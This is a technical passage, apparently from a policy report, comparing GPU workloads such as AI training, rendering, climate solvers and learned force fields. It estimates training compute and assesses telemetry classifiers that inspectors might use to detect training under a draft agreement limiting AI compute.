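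The positions, velocities and forces of 100,000 atoms take up only a few megabytes, and the list of neighbours takes up somewhat more. Many programs compute forces in 32-bit arithmetic and use 64 bits only for sums where rounding errors would build up. The steps are so short that a meter that reads once per second shows a nearly constant load.

A climate or fluid-dynamics solver stores quantities such as pressure, temperature and wind for every cell of a grid. At each step it reads the values in neighbouring cells, calculates what flows between them, and writes the new values. Climate models also calculate clouds and radiation, and they run some of these calculations only every few steps. When the grid is split across many chips, each chip must receive the outer layer of cells from neighbouring chips before it can take the next step.

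These messages are small but frequent. A block of 500 × 500 × 500 cells has about 1.5 million cells on its faces, or 12 megabytes for one 64-bit quantity. In a very simple solver, an H100 could finish the arithmetic for such a block in 0.6 milliseconds and send the faces over a 400-gigabit link in another 0.24 milliseconds. Its traffic would average 14 gigabytes per second, compared with 21 for the training example. A meter that only added up traffic might not tell the two apart, although training sends large bursts among all the chips and the solver sends small messages between neighbours. Real climate models do much more work per cell between messages, so their average would be lower.

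| Work | Precision | Arithmetic intensity | Tensor cores | Memory footprint | Communication | Rhythm | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a large network | 16-bit or lower, some 32-bit | High, often hundreds of FLOP per byte or more | Heavy use | Often nearly full | Large exchanges among all chips at each step | High power and pauses, repeating over fractions of a second to many seconds | Days to months |
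| Path-traced rendering | Mostly 32-bit | Low and irregular | Little, except to remove noise | Size of the scene, often many gigabytes | Almost none | Steady, with gaps between frames | Minutes to hours per frame |
| Game engine | 16- and 32-bit | Different at each stage | Short bursts for DLSS | Several gigabytes | Almost none between GPUs | 30 to 240 frames per second, varying with play | Minutes to hours |
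| Video encoding | Integers | Little meaning for separate circuits | Usually none | Often under a gigabyte | Almost none | Steady | Minutes to hours |
| Molecular dynamics | Mostly 32-bit, some 64-bit | Moderate to high for forces, low for other stages | Usually little | Small for most proteins | None on a single GPU | Very short steps that look steady | Hours to weeks |
| Climate or fluid solver | 64-bit, sometimes 32-bit | Low, from under 1 to several FLOP per byte | Usually little | Large, over many chips | Small messages between neighbours at each step | Regular steps, some heavier | Hours to months |

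These entries describe typical cases, and a particular program can differ from any of them. Rendering differs most clearly from large-scale training because its machines exchange very little data. A climate model is closer to training in its communication and rhythm, but its arithmetic is different.

### The roofline model

The roofline model estimates how fast a job can run from its arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations it performs per byte it moves to or from memory. OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool*, documentation from an open-source compiler project, gives the formula:

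attainable speed = min(peak speed, bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

A chip can't calculate faster than its arithmetic units allow, or use data faster than memory delivers it. A job is memory-bound if memory sets the limit and compute-bound if arithmetic does. By the figures in *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the Google DeepMind online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, 16-bit work on an H100 changes from memory-bound to compute-bound at 989 TFLOP/s ÷ 3.35 TB/s ≈ 295 FLOP per byte.

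**A matrix multiplication.** Let a layer with D = F = 8,192 process B = 4,096 tokens. The multiplication takes 2BDF operations. The chip reads X and W and writes the result, at 2 bytes per number, so it moves 2(BD + DF + BF) bytes. The arithmetic intensity is

BDF ÷ (BD + DF + BF) = 2,048 FLOP per byte.

Memory could support 3.35 × 2,048 ≈ 6,900 trillion operations per second, but the chip can perform only 989 trillion, so the job is compute-bound. If B is 1, as when a chatbot generates one word fragment for one user, the chip must still read the whole weight matrix but uses each weight only once, so the intensity falls to about 1 and the limit to 3.35 trillion.

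**A grid-based solver.** Suppose heat spreads through a solid block. The new temperature of a cell is a constant times its old temperature, plus another constant times the sum of its six neighbours. That takes 8 operations. If the chip keeps recently read cells close at hand, it needs to read one 64-bit number and write one per cell, or 16 bytes. The intensity is 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5, so the attainable speed is

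min(33.5, 3.35 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 trillion operations per second.

The 33.5 trillion figure is the H100's 64-bit peak on its ordinary arithmetic units, according to The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision*. The solver reaches 5 percent of that peak, and less than 0.2 percent of the 989 trillion that the draft agreement would count against the chip's owner. Practical solvers track more quantities and do more arithmetic per cell, but many remain well below the 10 FLOP per byte at which an H100's 64-bit units become the limit.

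The model does not include the wait before data arrives, so it can overestimate the speed of path tracing. The model is more useful for supercomputing workloads. Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, applied it to 75,703 jobs that ran in March 2025 on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at a national laboratory in California. They estimated each job's speed from how often its arithmetic units and memory were active, and classed 81 percent of the jobs as memory-bound. In 44 percent of jobs, only the 64-bit arithmetic units were significantly active. This suggests that Perlmutter mostly runs simulations, though the study does not sort its jobs into simulation and training.

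### Where single measures fail

Arithmetic intensity does not reliably separate training from other work, although the Perlmutter figures suggest that memory-bound jobs are science and compute-bound jobs are training. Inference is the first exception. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) measured 286 non-training configurations on an H100 NVL, a version of the H100 with more memory, and found that 101 of them (35 percent) fell inside training's range of arithmetic intensity.

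The equations for a training step explain most of this. The forward product involves three matrices, with BD, DF and BF entries. Each of the two backward products involves matrices of the same three sizes, so all three products have the same intensity, or ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic. Adding the backward pass triples the total arithmetic but leaves the intensity unchanged. Inference on a long prompt or a large batch of images can therefore match training closely. In the sweep, language models processing prompts at 32-bit precision matched it almost exactly, while language models generating text remained memory-bound.

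Of the 286 configurations, 277 were inference with image or language models, and the other nine ran an image network's forward pass without the backward pass. None was rendering or physical simulation, so the 35 percent does not measure how often those would overlap with training. It also depends on which batch sizes and models Rahman and Tajdari chose, not on how common they are in data centres, so it is not a false-positive rate for ordinary GPU users.

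For simulation, power measurements provide better evidence. In *Minos*, Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded the power used by AI and scientific programs on AMD MI300X chips every one or two milliseconds. They counted how often each program's power reached various levels relative to the chip's rated limit, then grouped similar programs. One run of LAMMPS, a molecular dynamics package, fell in the same high-power group as training for the image network ResNet-50, but the match was loose, since the two were the furthest apart within that group. Inference with the language model Qwen1.5-MoE was much closer to its nearest neighbour, a particle-physics simulation called MILC. The distance between them was 0.01, where zero means identical proportions of readings at each power level.

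Jain and colleagues wanted to manage power, not to detect training, and their method discards the order of the readings. It therefore can't distinguish two programs that spend the same share of time at each power level but in a different sequence. Even so, their results are a warning against any rule that relies on average or peak power. They also found that the same program could change groups with its input. A small MILC problem was memory-bound and drew little power, while a larger one used arithmetic and memory more evenly and drew more. Training was no more consistent, since a shortened run of LLaMA2-7B training on NVIDIA A100s was in the memory-intensive group.

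Total energy is no more reliable. Jain and colleagues saw more power spikes in compute-intensive programs, but on Perlmutter, memory-bound jobs tended to use more energy for the same number of GPU-hours. A plausible explanation is that Perlmutter's compute-bound jobs used their GPUs in short bursts. On a scale where 0 means constant use and values near 1 mean rare peaks, their median was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for memory-bound jobs. An inspector who looked only at total energy could not separate how demanding a calculation is from how often the chip performs it.

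Tensor-core activity is more specific to AI, but games also use those cores for DLSS, and recent data-centre chips can use them for 64-bit matrix arithmetic. On Perlmutter, 18 percent of jobs used both the tensor cores and the ordinary 64-bit units. Some of these jobs may have been simulations that call a fast matrix library, and others may have combined simulation with AI.

Job duration is even less useful for distinguishing training from simulation in a shared computing centre. The Perlmutter supercomputer stops any job that reaches 48 hours, so users with longer calculations save their results and submit another job. Months of training and months of climate simulation therefore both appear in the log as a series of short jobs.

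A pattern over time contains more information if the readings are frequent enough. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which reached 98 percent accuracy on their recordings, uses changes in power, memory and other signals over windows of several seconds or more. It takes one reading per second, so it can properly resolve only cycles longer than two seconds. The 0.19-second step in the training example would mostly blur into a steady load, as would the frames of a game. Perlmutter's monitoring takes a reading every ten seconds, so it would also miss many longer training cycles.

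### 64-bit arithmetic as a dividing line

Numerical precision seems to be a simpler test. A 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits, a 32-bit number about 7, and a common 16-bit format about 3. In that 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048, so a simulation that adds millions of small changes to a large value may lose them entirely. Neural networks tolerate low-precision arithmetic much better, but training programs usually keep 32-bit copies of the weights so that small changes can accumulate.

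Heavy use of the 64-bit units is therefore good evidence of simulation. A developer who trained on an H100's ordinary 64-bit units would give up about 97 percent of the chip's 16-bit speed. But, like the draft's limits on precision, the test doesn't help renderers or most molecular dynamics groups. It also can't rule out that an operator is running a 64-bit program as cover while training on other chips.

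Chip companies are giving 64-bit arithmetic less space. By Del Sozzo et al.'s measure, 64-bit speed in NVIDIA's best chips peaked with the H100 in 2022, a recent reversal obscured by the growth rates they calculated over nearly two decades. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026) lists the speeds of the H100's successors, shown here beside the H100's in trillions of operations per second.

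| Chip | Native 64-bit speed | 16-bit speed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 33.5 | 989 | 30 |
| B200 | 37 | 2,250 | 61 |
| B300 | 1.2 | 2,250 | 1,875 |
| Rubin | 33 | 4,000 | 121 |

The B200 counts as a decline from the H100 because the H100's tensor cores can double its 64-bit figure for matrix multiplication. The decline is most extreme on the B300, whose memory could supply the heat solver above at 7.7 × 0.5 ≈ 3.9 trillion operations per second, but whose 64-bit units can perform only 1.2 trillion. The solver is therefore compute-bound on a B300 and runs slower than on an H100, where it is memory-bound. On Rubin, which has 22 terabytes per second of bandwidth, the solver is memory-bound again and could reach 11 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA (2026) advertises Rubin for climate modelling and fluid dynamics, so the B300's low 64-bit throughput does not mean that the company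 has abandoned this market.

Scientists have responded by obtaining 64-bit results from the fast low-precision units. The main approach is the Ozaki scheme, which Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues proposed in 2012. A newer version uses the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one recover a whole number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. To multiply 17 by 23, for example, one can work with the remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13. These are 3, 6 and 4 for 17, and 2, 1 and 10 for 23. Multiplying each pair and taking remainders again gives 6, 6 and 1. The only number from 0 to 1,000 with those remainders is 391, the product of 17 and 23.

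Uchino and colleagues do this with whole matrices. They scale the 64-bit entries, truncate them to large integers, and make a matrix of small remainders for each divisor. The tensor cores multiply these matrices without rounding errors. The program then combines the results and reverses the scaling. With 8-bit integers, the method needs at least 14 divisors to match 64-bit precision.

NVIDIA has also cut the speed of 8-bit integer arithmetic from 4,500 trillion operations per second on the B200 to 150 trillion on the B300. Uchino and colleagues therefore adapted the method to 8-bit floating-point numbers, which remain fast. The format they use skips some whole numbers beyond −16 and 16, so they split each remainder into two parts and multiply the parts separately. With carefully chosen divisors, they need only 12, with three multiplications for each, so 36 low-precision multiplications replace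 one at 64 bits.

This is still a large gain on a B300. Dividing its 8-bit floating-point speed of 4,500 trillion operations per second by 36 gives 125 trillion, about 100 times its native 64-bit speed, before accounting for the overhead of converting the matrices. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) models this overhead in more detail and estimates a ceiling of 135 trillion on the slightly faster GB300, whose native 64-bit speed is about 1.4 trillion. The 125 and 135 trillion figures are projections, and a real program would be slower.

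Mukunoki (2025), in *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, ran 64-bit matrix multiplication on the 8-bit tensor cores of an NVIDIA RTX Blackwell GPU and replaced the remaining 64-bit steps with integer operations. During this calculation, a monitor would record activity on the tensor cores but none on the 64-bit units. NVIDIA has added 64-bit emulation to cuBLAS, its standard library for matrix arithmetic, and reports a 1.5-fold speed-up in the materials-science program Quantum Espresso. It also reports that a related method, which builds 32-bit results from 16-bit arithmetic, makes matrix products 2.4 times faster in a weather-forecasting library.

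How widely emulated 64-bit arithmetic is adopted depends partly on its accuracy. NVIDIA describes a system that examines the input, chooses settings that make emulation at least as accurate as native 64-bit arithmetic, and switches back to the native units when emulation offers no benefit. Dataconomy reports that AMD, NVIDIA's rival, considers the method good mainly for well-conditioned problems, in which small errors in the input cause only small errors in the result.

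Emulation also helps only with matrix multiplication. The heat solver has no large matrices to multiply, so it would still use the 64-bit units, and inspectors could still recognise it by that use. The false positives would occur in materials science, quantum chemistry and other fields whose programs spend much of their time on matrix products. A routine software update could switch those programs to emulation and make their owners look more like AI developers.

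Laboratories can avoid some of this by buying different chips. Del Sozzo et al. find that AMD's best data-centre GPU of 2025 was about 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's at native 64-bit arithmetic. Wccftech's *AMD MI430X Is The “Highest Performance” FP64 GPU Ever Built* reports that AMD's next scientific chip will reach up to 200 trillion operations per second without emulation. NVIDIA quotes the same speed for Rubin with emulation. An inspector who relied on 64-bit activity could therefore reach different conclusions about two laboratories running the same simulation on different chips.

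## Published cases of rendering and simulation that train neural networks

An inspector who could see every operation on a chip still could not always classify its work as either training or non-AI work. Some rendering and simulation programs train a neural network as one of their steps, and many more run a network that someone else trained. The draft agreement's rules for such jobs depend on how much training they contain. Training runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, and those above 10²⁴ FLOP are banned.

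Few papers on graphics or science report FLOP, but many report their hardware and training time, which is enough for a rough estimate:

training FLOP ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation, the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves, is the least certain number in the formula. In *AERIS*, Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues (2025) measured 22 to 38 percent while training weather models of different sizes on two supercomputers. *Geospatial Diffusion-based Evolution Synthesis (GeoDES) for Storm-Centered Weather Augmentation* (2026) estimates 62 percent for Microsoft's weather model Aurora, but for making forecasts, not training. The estimates below assume 30 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak unless they say otherwise. That peak, in trillions of operations per second, is 989 for an H100, 312 for the older A100, 125 for the still older V100 and 275 for Google's TPU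 v4.

### Upscaling and denoising

DLSS enlarges a game's image using earlier frames and data on how objects are moving. Denoising networks learn from pairs of grainy and clean images, and let a path tracer follow fewer light paths per pixel. Film studios use these networks too. In 2017 Steve Bako and colleagues, some of them at Pixar and Disney, trained a denoiser on frames from *Finding Dory* and tested it on frames from *Cars 3* and *Coco*.

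NVIDIA trains the DLSS network, and the player's card only runs it. In PC Gamer's *Turns out there's 'a big supercomputer at Nvidia… running 24/7'* (2025), NVIDIA's Bryan Catanzaro describes a machine with many thousands of the company's latest GPUs that had been used for DLSS year-round for six years. His team looks for games where the image flickers or blurs, adds examples to the training data, retrains the network and tests it on hundreds of games.

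Catanzaro gave no size for any single training run. A thousand H100s would perform 10²³ operations in about four days and 10²⁴ in 39 days. Whether DLSS training exceeds the draft's limits depends on what counts as one run, which the draft's definition does not settle. If every retraining starts from scratch and counts separately, DLSS may well stay under the draft's ban. If NVIDIA continues from older weights, the draft's lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for models that predate the agreement applies. If six years of work on one product count as one run, the total is far over any limit.

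Some graphics programs train neural networks on the player's own card. The Neural Radiance Cache, which NVIDIA offers to game developers, is a very small network that estimates indirect light. The path tracer follows most rays for a single bounce, and the network predicts the light that further bounces would have added. Training continues during play so that the network adapts to the current scene. This counts as training because it updates the network's weights, but it uses very little compute. An RTX 5090 that did nothing else, at its full 16-bit speed, would need 18 months to reach 10²² FLOP.

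Game developers are also starting to train networks. To use what NVIDIA calls neural shaders, a developer trains a small network to approximate the output of a slow piece of graphics code, such as the code for a material with several translucent layers, and ships the network with the game. NVIDIA (2026) has since announced DLSS 5, in which a network adds lighting and materials to the frame. A studio that wanted to avoid AI entirely would have to give up a growing share of its ordinary tools.

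### Scenes from photographs

Visual-effects artists and game developers often want a 3D copy of a real place. In 2020, Ben Mildenhall and colleagues introduced the neural radiance field, which is one way to make it. A small network takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and returns a colour and a density. To draw a pixel, the program runs the network on many points along a ray and adds up the results. It compares the pixel with a photograph taken from the same position, runs a backward pass through the sum and the network, and adjusts the weights. Once the rendered pictures match the photographs, the weights serve as the 3D model. The original version took one to two days per scene on a V100, or at most about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

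Gaussian splatting (Bernhard Kerbl and colleagues, 2023) does the same job without a network. It represents the scene as millions of soft, coloured ellipsoids. The program projects them onto the image, blends them, compares the result with the photograph and works backward to find how much each ellipsoid's position, shape, opacity and colour contributed to the error. It then adjusts them all with Adam, an update method that many AI developers also use. In the standard version, each ellipsoid has 59 adjustable numbers, so a scene with 3 million ellipsoids has 177 million adjustable numbers. That is about five times the 36 million weights in the copy of GraphCast, a weather network, that *GraphCast-Mamba* (2026) builds on. But fitting a scene takes only around 40 minutes on one workstation card, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in 32-bit arithmetic.

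On the most natural reading, the draft treats these two methods differently. Its definition of a training run covers only an AI's parameters, which Scher and colleagues explain as numbers that specify how information moves through a neural network. That includes a radiance field but not a set of ellipsoids, although an artist may use either one to copy the same room. The draft defines AI more loosely, to include systems that learn from experience and improve, and Scher and colleagues admit that this definition may be too broad. The difference between the two methods has no practical effect at these sizes, but under a ban on all training it would determine which of the two programs a studio could legally run.

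### Learned force fields

Density functional theory gives accurate forces for a molecular dynamics simulation by working out how the electrons arrange themselves, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms. Chemists therefore train a neural network on a large set of these calculations and use it to predict the forces during the simulation. Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025), in *UMA*, trained a family of neural-network force fields at Meta on about 500 million atomic structures. Calculations that used to take hours now take less than a second.

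Their largest model, UMA-L, spent 25 days in its first training stage on 128 H100s. Twenty-five days is 25 × 86,400 = 2.16 million seconds, so the formula gives

128 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.30 × (2.16 × 10⁶) ≈ 8.2 × 10²² FLOP.

This leaves out six more days of fine-tuning. Wood and colleagues give their training budget as on the order of 10²² FLOP, which would mean utilisation of only about 4 percent. That is plausible, because these networks gather data from irregular sets of neighbouring atoms and do smaller matrix multiplications than a language model. Either way, the run is around or above the level at which the draft requires approval and well below the level it bans. But an inspector who knew only the hardware and the dates could overestimate the total FLOP eightfold.

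Most force fields take much less compute to train. *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (2026) reports 1,402 GPU-hours on H100s for the main training of its model, Tuga-FF. *ILMlip* (2026) lists about 23 GPU-hours for the first stage of one of its small models. Some groups use gaming cards. In *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), an older design called SchNet took about two days to train on an RTX 4090.

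Running a force field can look like training one. The force on an atom is the negative slope of the energy with respect to its position, F = −∂E/∂x. Many force fields, including the small and medium UMA models, predict the energy with a forward pass and then compute the slope with a backward pass. The program then moves the atoms and leaves the weights fixed. The simulation therefore repeats a forward pass, a backward pass and an update, as training does. The computing loads are also similar in size. *IANN* (2026) compares seven designs and finds that a training step takes 2.2 to 3.0 times as long as one inference call.

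Running the network also takes substantial GPU time compared with training it. Wood and colleagues found that an H100 can run the original small UMA model 16 times per second on 1,000 atoms. At 2 femtoseconds per step, simulating one nanosecond of motion takes 8.7 hours, and simulating 160 nanoseconds takes about as many GPU-hours as the main training of Tuga-FF.

Simulation and training can also alternate within one project. In active learning, a program simulates a molecule with the current force field, picks out arrangements of atoms that the network has seen too little of, calculates those accurately with density functional theory, fine-tunes the network on the results and repeats the cycle. *Stein Kernelized Molecular Dynamics for Active Learning of Interatomic Potentials* (2026) applied this to a silicon surface. The density functional theory calculations took about 3,060 GPU-hours,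 and simulation and fine-tuning together took about 60. A chemist could accurately describe at least 98 percent of the job's GPU time as materials simulation, but a monitor could also correctly report training, which took up some of the remaining 2 percent.

### Learned weather models

A learned weather model is trained on decades of past weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere at every grid point and predicts the state some hours later without solving physical equations, then uses its prediction as the next input. Training takes a lot of computation, but the trained model needs little to make a forecast. PARADIS, the model in *Learning to Advect* (2026), produces a ten-day global forecast in about 35 seconds on one H100.

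Several of these models are large enough to concern a regulator. In *One2N*, Tan, Tian and colleagues (2026) list the training hardware of earlier global models next to that of their own. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (2026) describes three training stages for the latest version of NVIDIA's FourCastNet, on up to 1,024 H100s. *West-WRF AI 2-km* (2026) describes a regional model for rain and water vapour that took nine days to train on 64 H100s. The table converts these figures and those for the force fields above.

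| Model | Predicts | Hardware and time | Estimated FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast-Mamba | Weather | 1 A100, 23 hours | 8 × 10¹⁸ | *GraphCast-Mamba* |
| ILMlip, small, first stage | Forces on atoms | about 23 GPU-hours, H100 class | 2 × 10¹⁹ | *ILMlip* |
| One2N | Weather | 1 A800, 4 weeks | 2 × 10²⁰ | Tan and colleagues |
| Tuga-FF, main training | Forces on atoms | 7 H100s, 200 hours | 1.5 × 10²¹ | *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* |
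| PARADIS | Weather | 16 H100s, 8 days | 3.3 × 10²¹ | *Learning to Advect* |
| Aurora (Microsoft) | Weather | 32 A100s, 2.5 weeks | 4.5 × 10²¹ | Tan and colleagues |
| GraphCast | Weather | 32 TPU v4s, 4 weeks | 6.4 × 10²¹ | Tan and colleagues |
| Pangu-Weather, each of 4 | Weather | 192 V100s, 16 days | 1.0 × 10²² | Tan and colleagues |
| West-WRF AI | Regional weather | 64 H100s, 9 days | 1.5 × 10²² | *West-WRF AI 2-km* |
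| NeuralGCM | Weather | 256 TPU v4s, 3 weeks | 3.8 × 10²² | Tan and colleagues |
| UMA-L, first stage | Forces on atoms | 128 H100s, 25 days | 8.2 × 10²² | Wood and colleagues |
| FourCastNet 3 | Weather | 256 to 1,024 H100s, 101 hours | 9.6 × 10²² | *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* |
| AERIS, 40 billion weights | Weather | 60,480 Intel GPUs, 15 hours | 5.5 × 10²³ | Hatanpää and colleagues |

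The AERIS figure does not rely on an assumed utilisation, because Hatanpää and colleagues measured 10.21 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on the Aurora supercomputer (unrelated to Microsoft's model of the same name). They project that a complete run at that speed would take 15 hours. Aurora would reach 10²² FLOP in 16 minutes and 10²⁴ in 27 hours.

None of the thirteen reaches the ban threshold, and five are clearly above the approval line at 30 percent utilisation. For those near the line, the result depends on the assumed utilisation. At 10 percent, West-WRF AI drops below it, and at 60 percent GraphCast rises above it. Pangu-Weather's result also depends on whether a regulator adds up its four separate networks, which cover forecast steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Together they total about 4 × 10²², but counted separately they are borderline. If its developers used ordinary 32-bit arithmetic,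 which is much slower on a V100, the true figures are several times lower.

PARADIS shows how much a group could do without oversight under the draft. It used 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, and its total training compute was about a third of the approval threshold.

### Backward passes through physical equations

Scientists also use gradient descent on equations that contain no neural network. In differentiable simulation, the program can work out how its final result would change if any of its inputs changed slightly. Suppose an object at 100 °C cools in a room at 0 °C, and loses a fraction k of its temperature every minute. After two minutes its temperature is 100(1 − k)². If the first guess is k = 0.1, the simulation predicts 81 °C, but a thermometer shows 64 °C. The squared error is 17² = 289. Its slope with respect to k is

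2 × 17 × (−200)(1 − 0.1) = −6,120,

so a larger k would reduce the error. Moving k by 0.00001 times the slope, in the opposite direction, gives 0.161, and the prediction falls to 70.4 °C. A few more rounds bring k close to the true value of 0.2.

Engineers use the same procedure to improve the shape of a wing, with millions of grid cells instead of one temperature. Weather services have long used it to prepare forecasts. Since 1997, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has used it to adjust its estimate of the atmosphere's starting state until a short simulation fits the observations. Each round runs the equations forward, then works backward to find which starting values caused the mismatch. A monitor that looked for alternating forward and backward passes could mistake this work for training.

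NeuralGCM combines both kinds of work. It solves the large-scale equations of air flow with a conventional solver and uses neural networks for processes such as clouds. Its developers trained the networks by running the backward pass through the solver as well. Read literally, the draft counts the entire process that optimises the weights, so the FLOP total would include the physics. A finer grid could then push a hybrid model over the limit without making its networks any larger.

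For One2N, Tan and colleagues kept NeuralGCM's weights fixed and trained a second network to correct and sharpen its forecasts. For four weeks, one chip solved physical equations, ran NeuralGCM's networks and trained the new one, so the job could accurately be called simulation, inference or training.

The number of these users affected by a rule therefore depends on how the rule defines training. The table applies four possible tests, from broadest to narrowest.

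| Job | Runs a backward pass | Adjusts stored values by gradient descent | Adjusts network weights | Adjusts weights, above 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game with DLSS | No | No | No | No |
| Game with Neural Radiance Cache | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neural radiance field | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gaussian splatting | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Molecular dynamics with a trained force field | Often | No | No | No |
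| Fitting a forecast's starting state | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Training a force field | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Training a weather model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

A ban on all weight updates would make it illegal to play some games as their developers designed them. The draft's approach, which combines the last two columns, affects only a few large laboratories in the table.

### What a rule could exempt

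The carve-outs for medicine and self-driving cars in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement could extend to safety evaluations and anything else that the head of the technical body considers safe. A carve-out could allow supervised training even above 10²⁴ FLOP, or a presumption of approval between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A force field for drug design might qualify as medical technology, but a weather model would need the head of the technical body to consider it safe. Even a genuine weather project can advance AI in general. Hatanpää and colleagues took parts of their network's design from the Llama 3 language models, and they present their method for splitting training across thousands of chips as one that other transformer networks could use. The draft lists such parallelism strategies among the methods used to create frontier models, so a project with a harmless purpose would still have produced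 something the agreement is meant to restrict.

The draft relies mainly on a size limit, which works very well for graphics but is less reliable for science. If the limit fell threefold each year to keep pace with better algorithms, it would drop from 10²² to 3.3 × 10²¹ after one year and 1.1 × 10²¹ after two. Ten of the thirteen models above would then need approval, although none would have become more dangerous.

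**Type of model.** Above 10²² FLOP, the draft permits only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues also want to make clear that obviously safe systems, such as spellcheckers and image recognition, fall outside the definition of AI, but they warn that a narrow definition would encourage developers to invent methods that escape it. Network design is a poor basis for an exemption, since weather models and language models both use transformers. Training data would distinguish them better. AERIS, for example, learned from 16 terabytes of weather records and no text. But someone could disguise text as a grid of numbers, so inspectors would have to examine the data, which would make the exemption a licence in practice.

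The draft's approval process for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP is in effect a licence, and the developer must submit the data before the run begins. This suits AERIS, whose data set was complete before training started, but works badly for active learning, where the simulation produces training data during the run. The technical body may approve small changes to the training procedure beforehand, but it is unclear from the draft whether new data would count as a small change. The silicon project was far too small to need a licence. A project the size of UMA that worked the same way would need one, and its developers might have to stop for approval each time the simulation produced new data.

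## Experiments that identify what a chip is running

A workload classifier is a program that uses a chip's readings to estimate what kind of job the chip is running. Its makers train it on recordings of known jobs and test it on new ones. A film studio or a climate group needs to know how often the classifier would label its work as AI training. Three studies from 2026 offer some evidence, but all three recorded more AI work than non-AI work, and only one included rendering.

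### Earlier work with cooperative users

Supercomputing centres already had reasons to find out what people were running. In 2014, for example, some researchers used an American government supercomputer to mine cryptocurrency. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) tried to identify programs from the electric current flowing into a rack of 36 computers without GPUs at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They ran twelve small scientific programs fifty times each, trained a classifier on some of the recordings and tested whether it could identify the programs in the rest.

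Two of the programs finished too quickly to classify. The classifier identified three of the remaining ten perfectly, but it found only 3 percent of the samples of one equation solver. When it named a sorting program, it was right 17 percent of the time. Copos and Peisert also added recordings together to imitate several jobs on one rack. Accuracy fell as they added more, and wrong identifications increased faster than missed ones. The classifier could only choose among programs it had learned, so it could not recognise an unfamiliar one.

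In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published recordings from seven GPU sensors for 3,430 jobs and invited others to identify which of 26 neural networks each job was training. Their best classifier was right 93 percent of the time when given a minute of data from the middle of a job. None of their classifiers did better than 83 percent on the first minute, probably because most jobs begin by loading data in much the same way.

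Rahman and Tajdari cite the work of Tang and colleagues as evidence that a classifier can separate AI from other computing. The data can't support that claim, because every labelled job was training a neural network. Tang and colleagues planned to add other scientific applications later. Their 26 labels also describe a network's design rather than its purpose, and one of them is the force field SchNet.

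### Nine signals on nine GPU models

Rahman and Tajdari included non-AI work in their June 2026 study. They used nine readings that NVIDIA's management software already provides: how busy the chip is, how busy its memory is, how full the memory is, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the main processor. Collecting these once per second does not measurably slow the job. They made 1,404 recordings on nine models of NVIDIA graphics processor, from a laptop card to the B200.

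| Work | Runs |
|---|---|
| Training | 867 |
| Inference | 352 |
| Scientific calculations | 65 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 |
| Rendering or video processing | 36 |
| Idle chip | 34 |
| Other non-AI work | 14 |

Arithmetic intensity alone had failed in the 286-configuration sweep, so the classifier divides each recording into 30-second windows and calculates 166 statistics for each window. These include the average power, how much the power varies and whether it follows a repeating pattern. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies the window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the statistics and votes for a class.

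Rahman and Tajdari split the runs into five groups and tested the classifier on each group after training it on the other four. They kept all windows from one run in the same group, so the classifier was never tested on a run it had been trained on. It labelled 98.21 percent of windows correctly. It identified 98.90 percent of the windows from training workloads and wrongly labelled 3.06 percent of the other windows as training.

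These figures cover 26,496 windows from 1,396 runs. Another eight runs were too short to use. The training runs include 421 in which Rahman and Tajdari disguised the training, and detection is generally less reliable when operators disguise training. The non-training windows combine inference with all the non-AI work, so the 3.06 percent is an average over chatbots, image recognition, simulations, rendering and idle chips. The paper gives no separate rate for any of them.

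The average could include very different error rates for different kinds of work. The published percentages imply about 12,300 windows that were not training, of which the classifier mislabelled about 376. Rendering and video made up 36 of the 537 runs that were not training, or 6.7 percent, which would be about 820 windows if every run produced the same number. The error rate for rendering and video could then be anywhere from zero, if all the mistakes were on inference, to 376 ÷ 820 ≈ 46 percent, if they were all on these runs. A rate of 46 percent is very unlikely, since inference has more in common with training than rendering and video do, but the average doesn't rule it out.

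Rahman and Tajdari also report 100 percent accuracy on new, undisguised runs when the classifier has seen other runs from the same GPU model. This is hard to reconcile with the 3.06 percent false positive rate, because the inference and non-AI work behind those false positives was also undisguised. The two figures may come from differently trained classifiers, and learning to catch disguised training may make a classifier more likely to mislabel ordinary work.

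### Consumer cards and the choice of threshold

Some of the weaker results came from consumer cards, which a small render farm is likely to own. When Rahman and Tajdari trained and tested the classifier on one GPU model at a time, it was 95.14 percent accurate on the RTX 4050 laptop card and 97.57 percent accurate on the RTX 5090. It was at least 99.4 percent accurate on every data-centre model. Not all gaming cards gave weaker results, since the classifier was 99.93 percent accurate on the RTX 5080.

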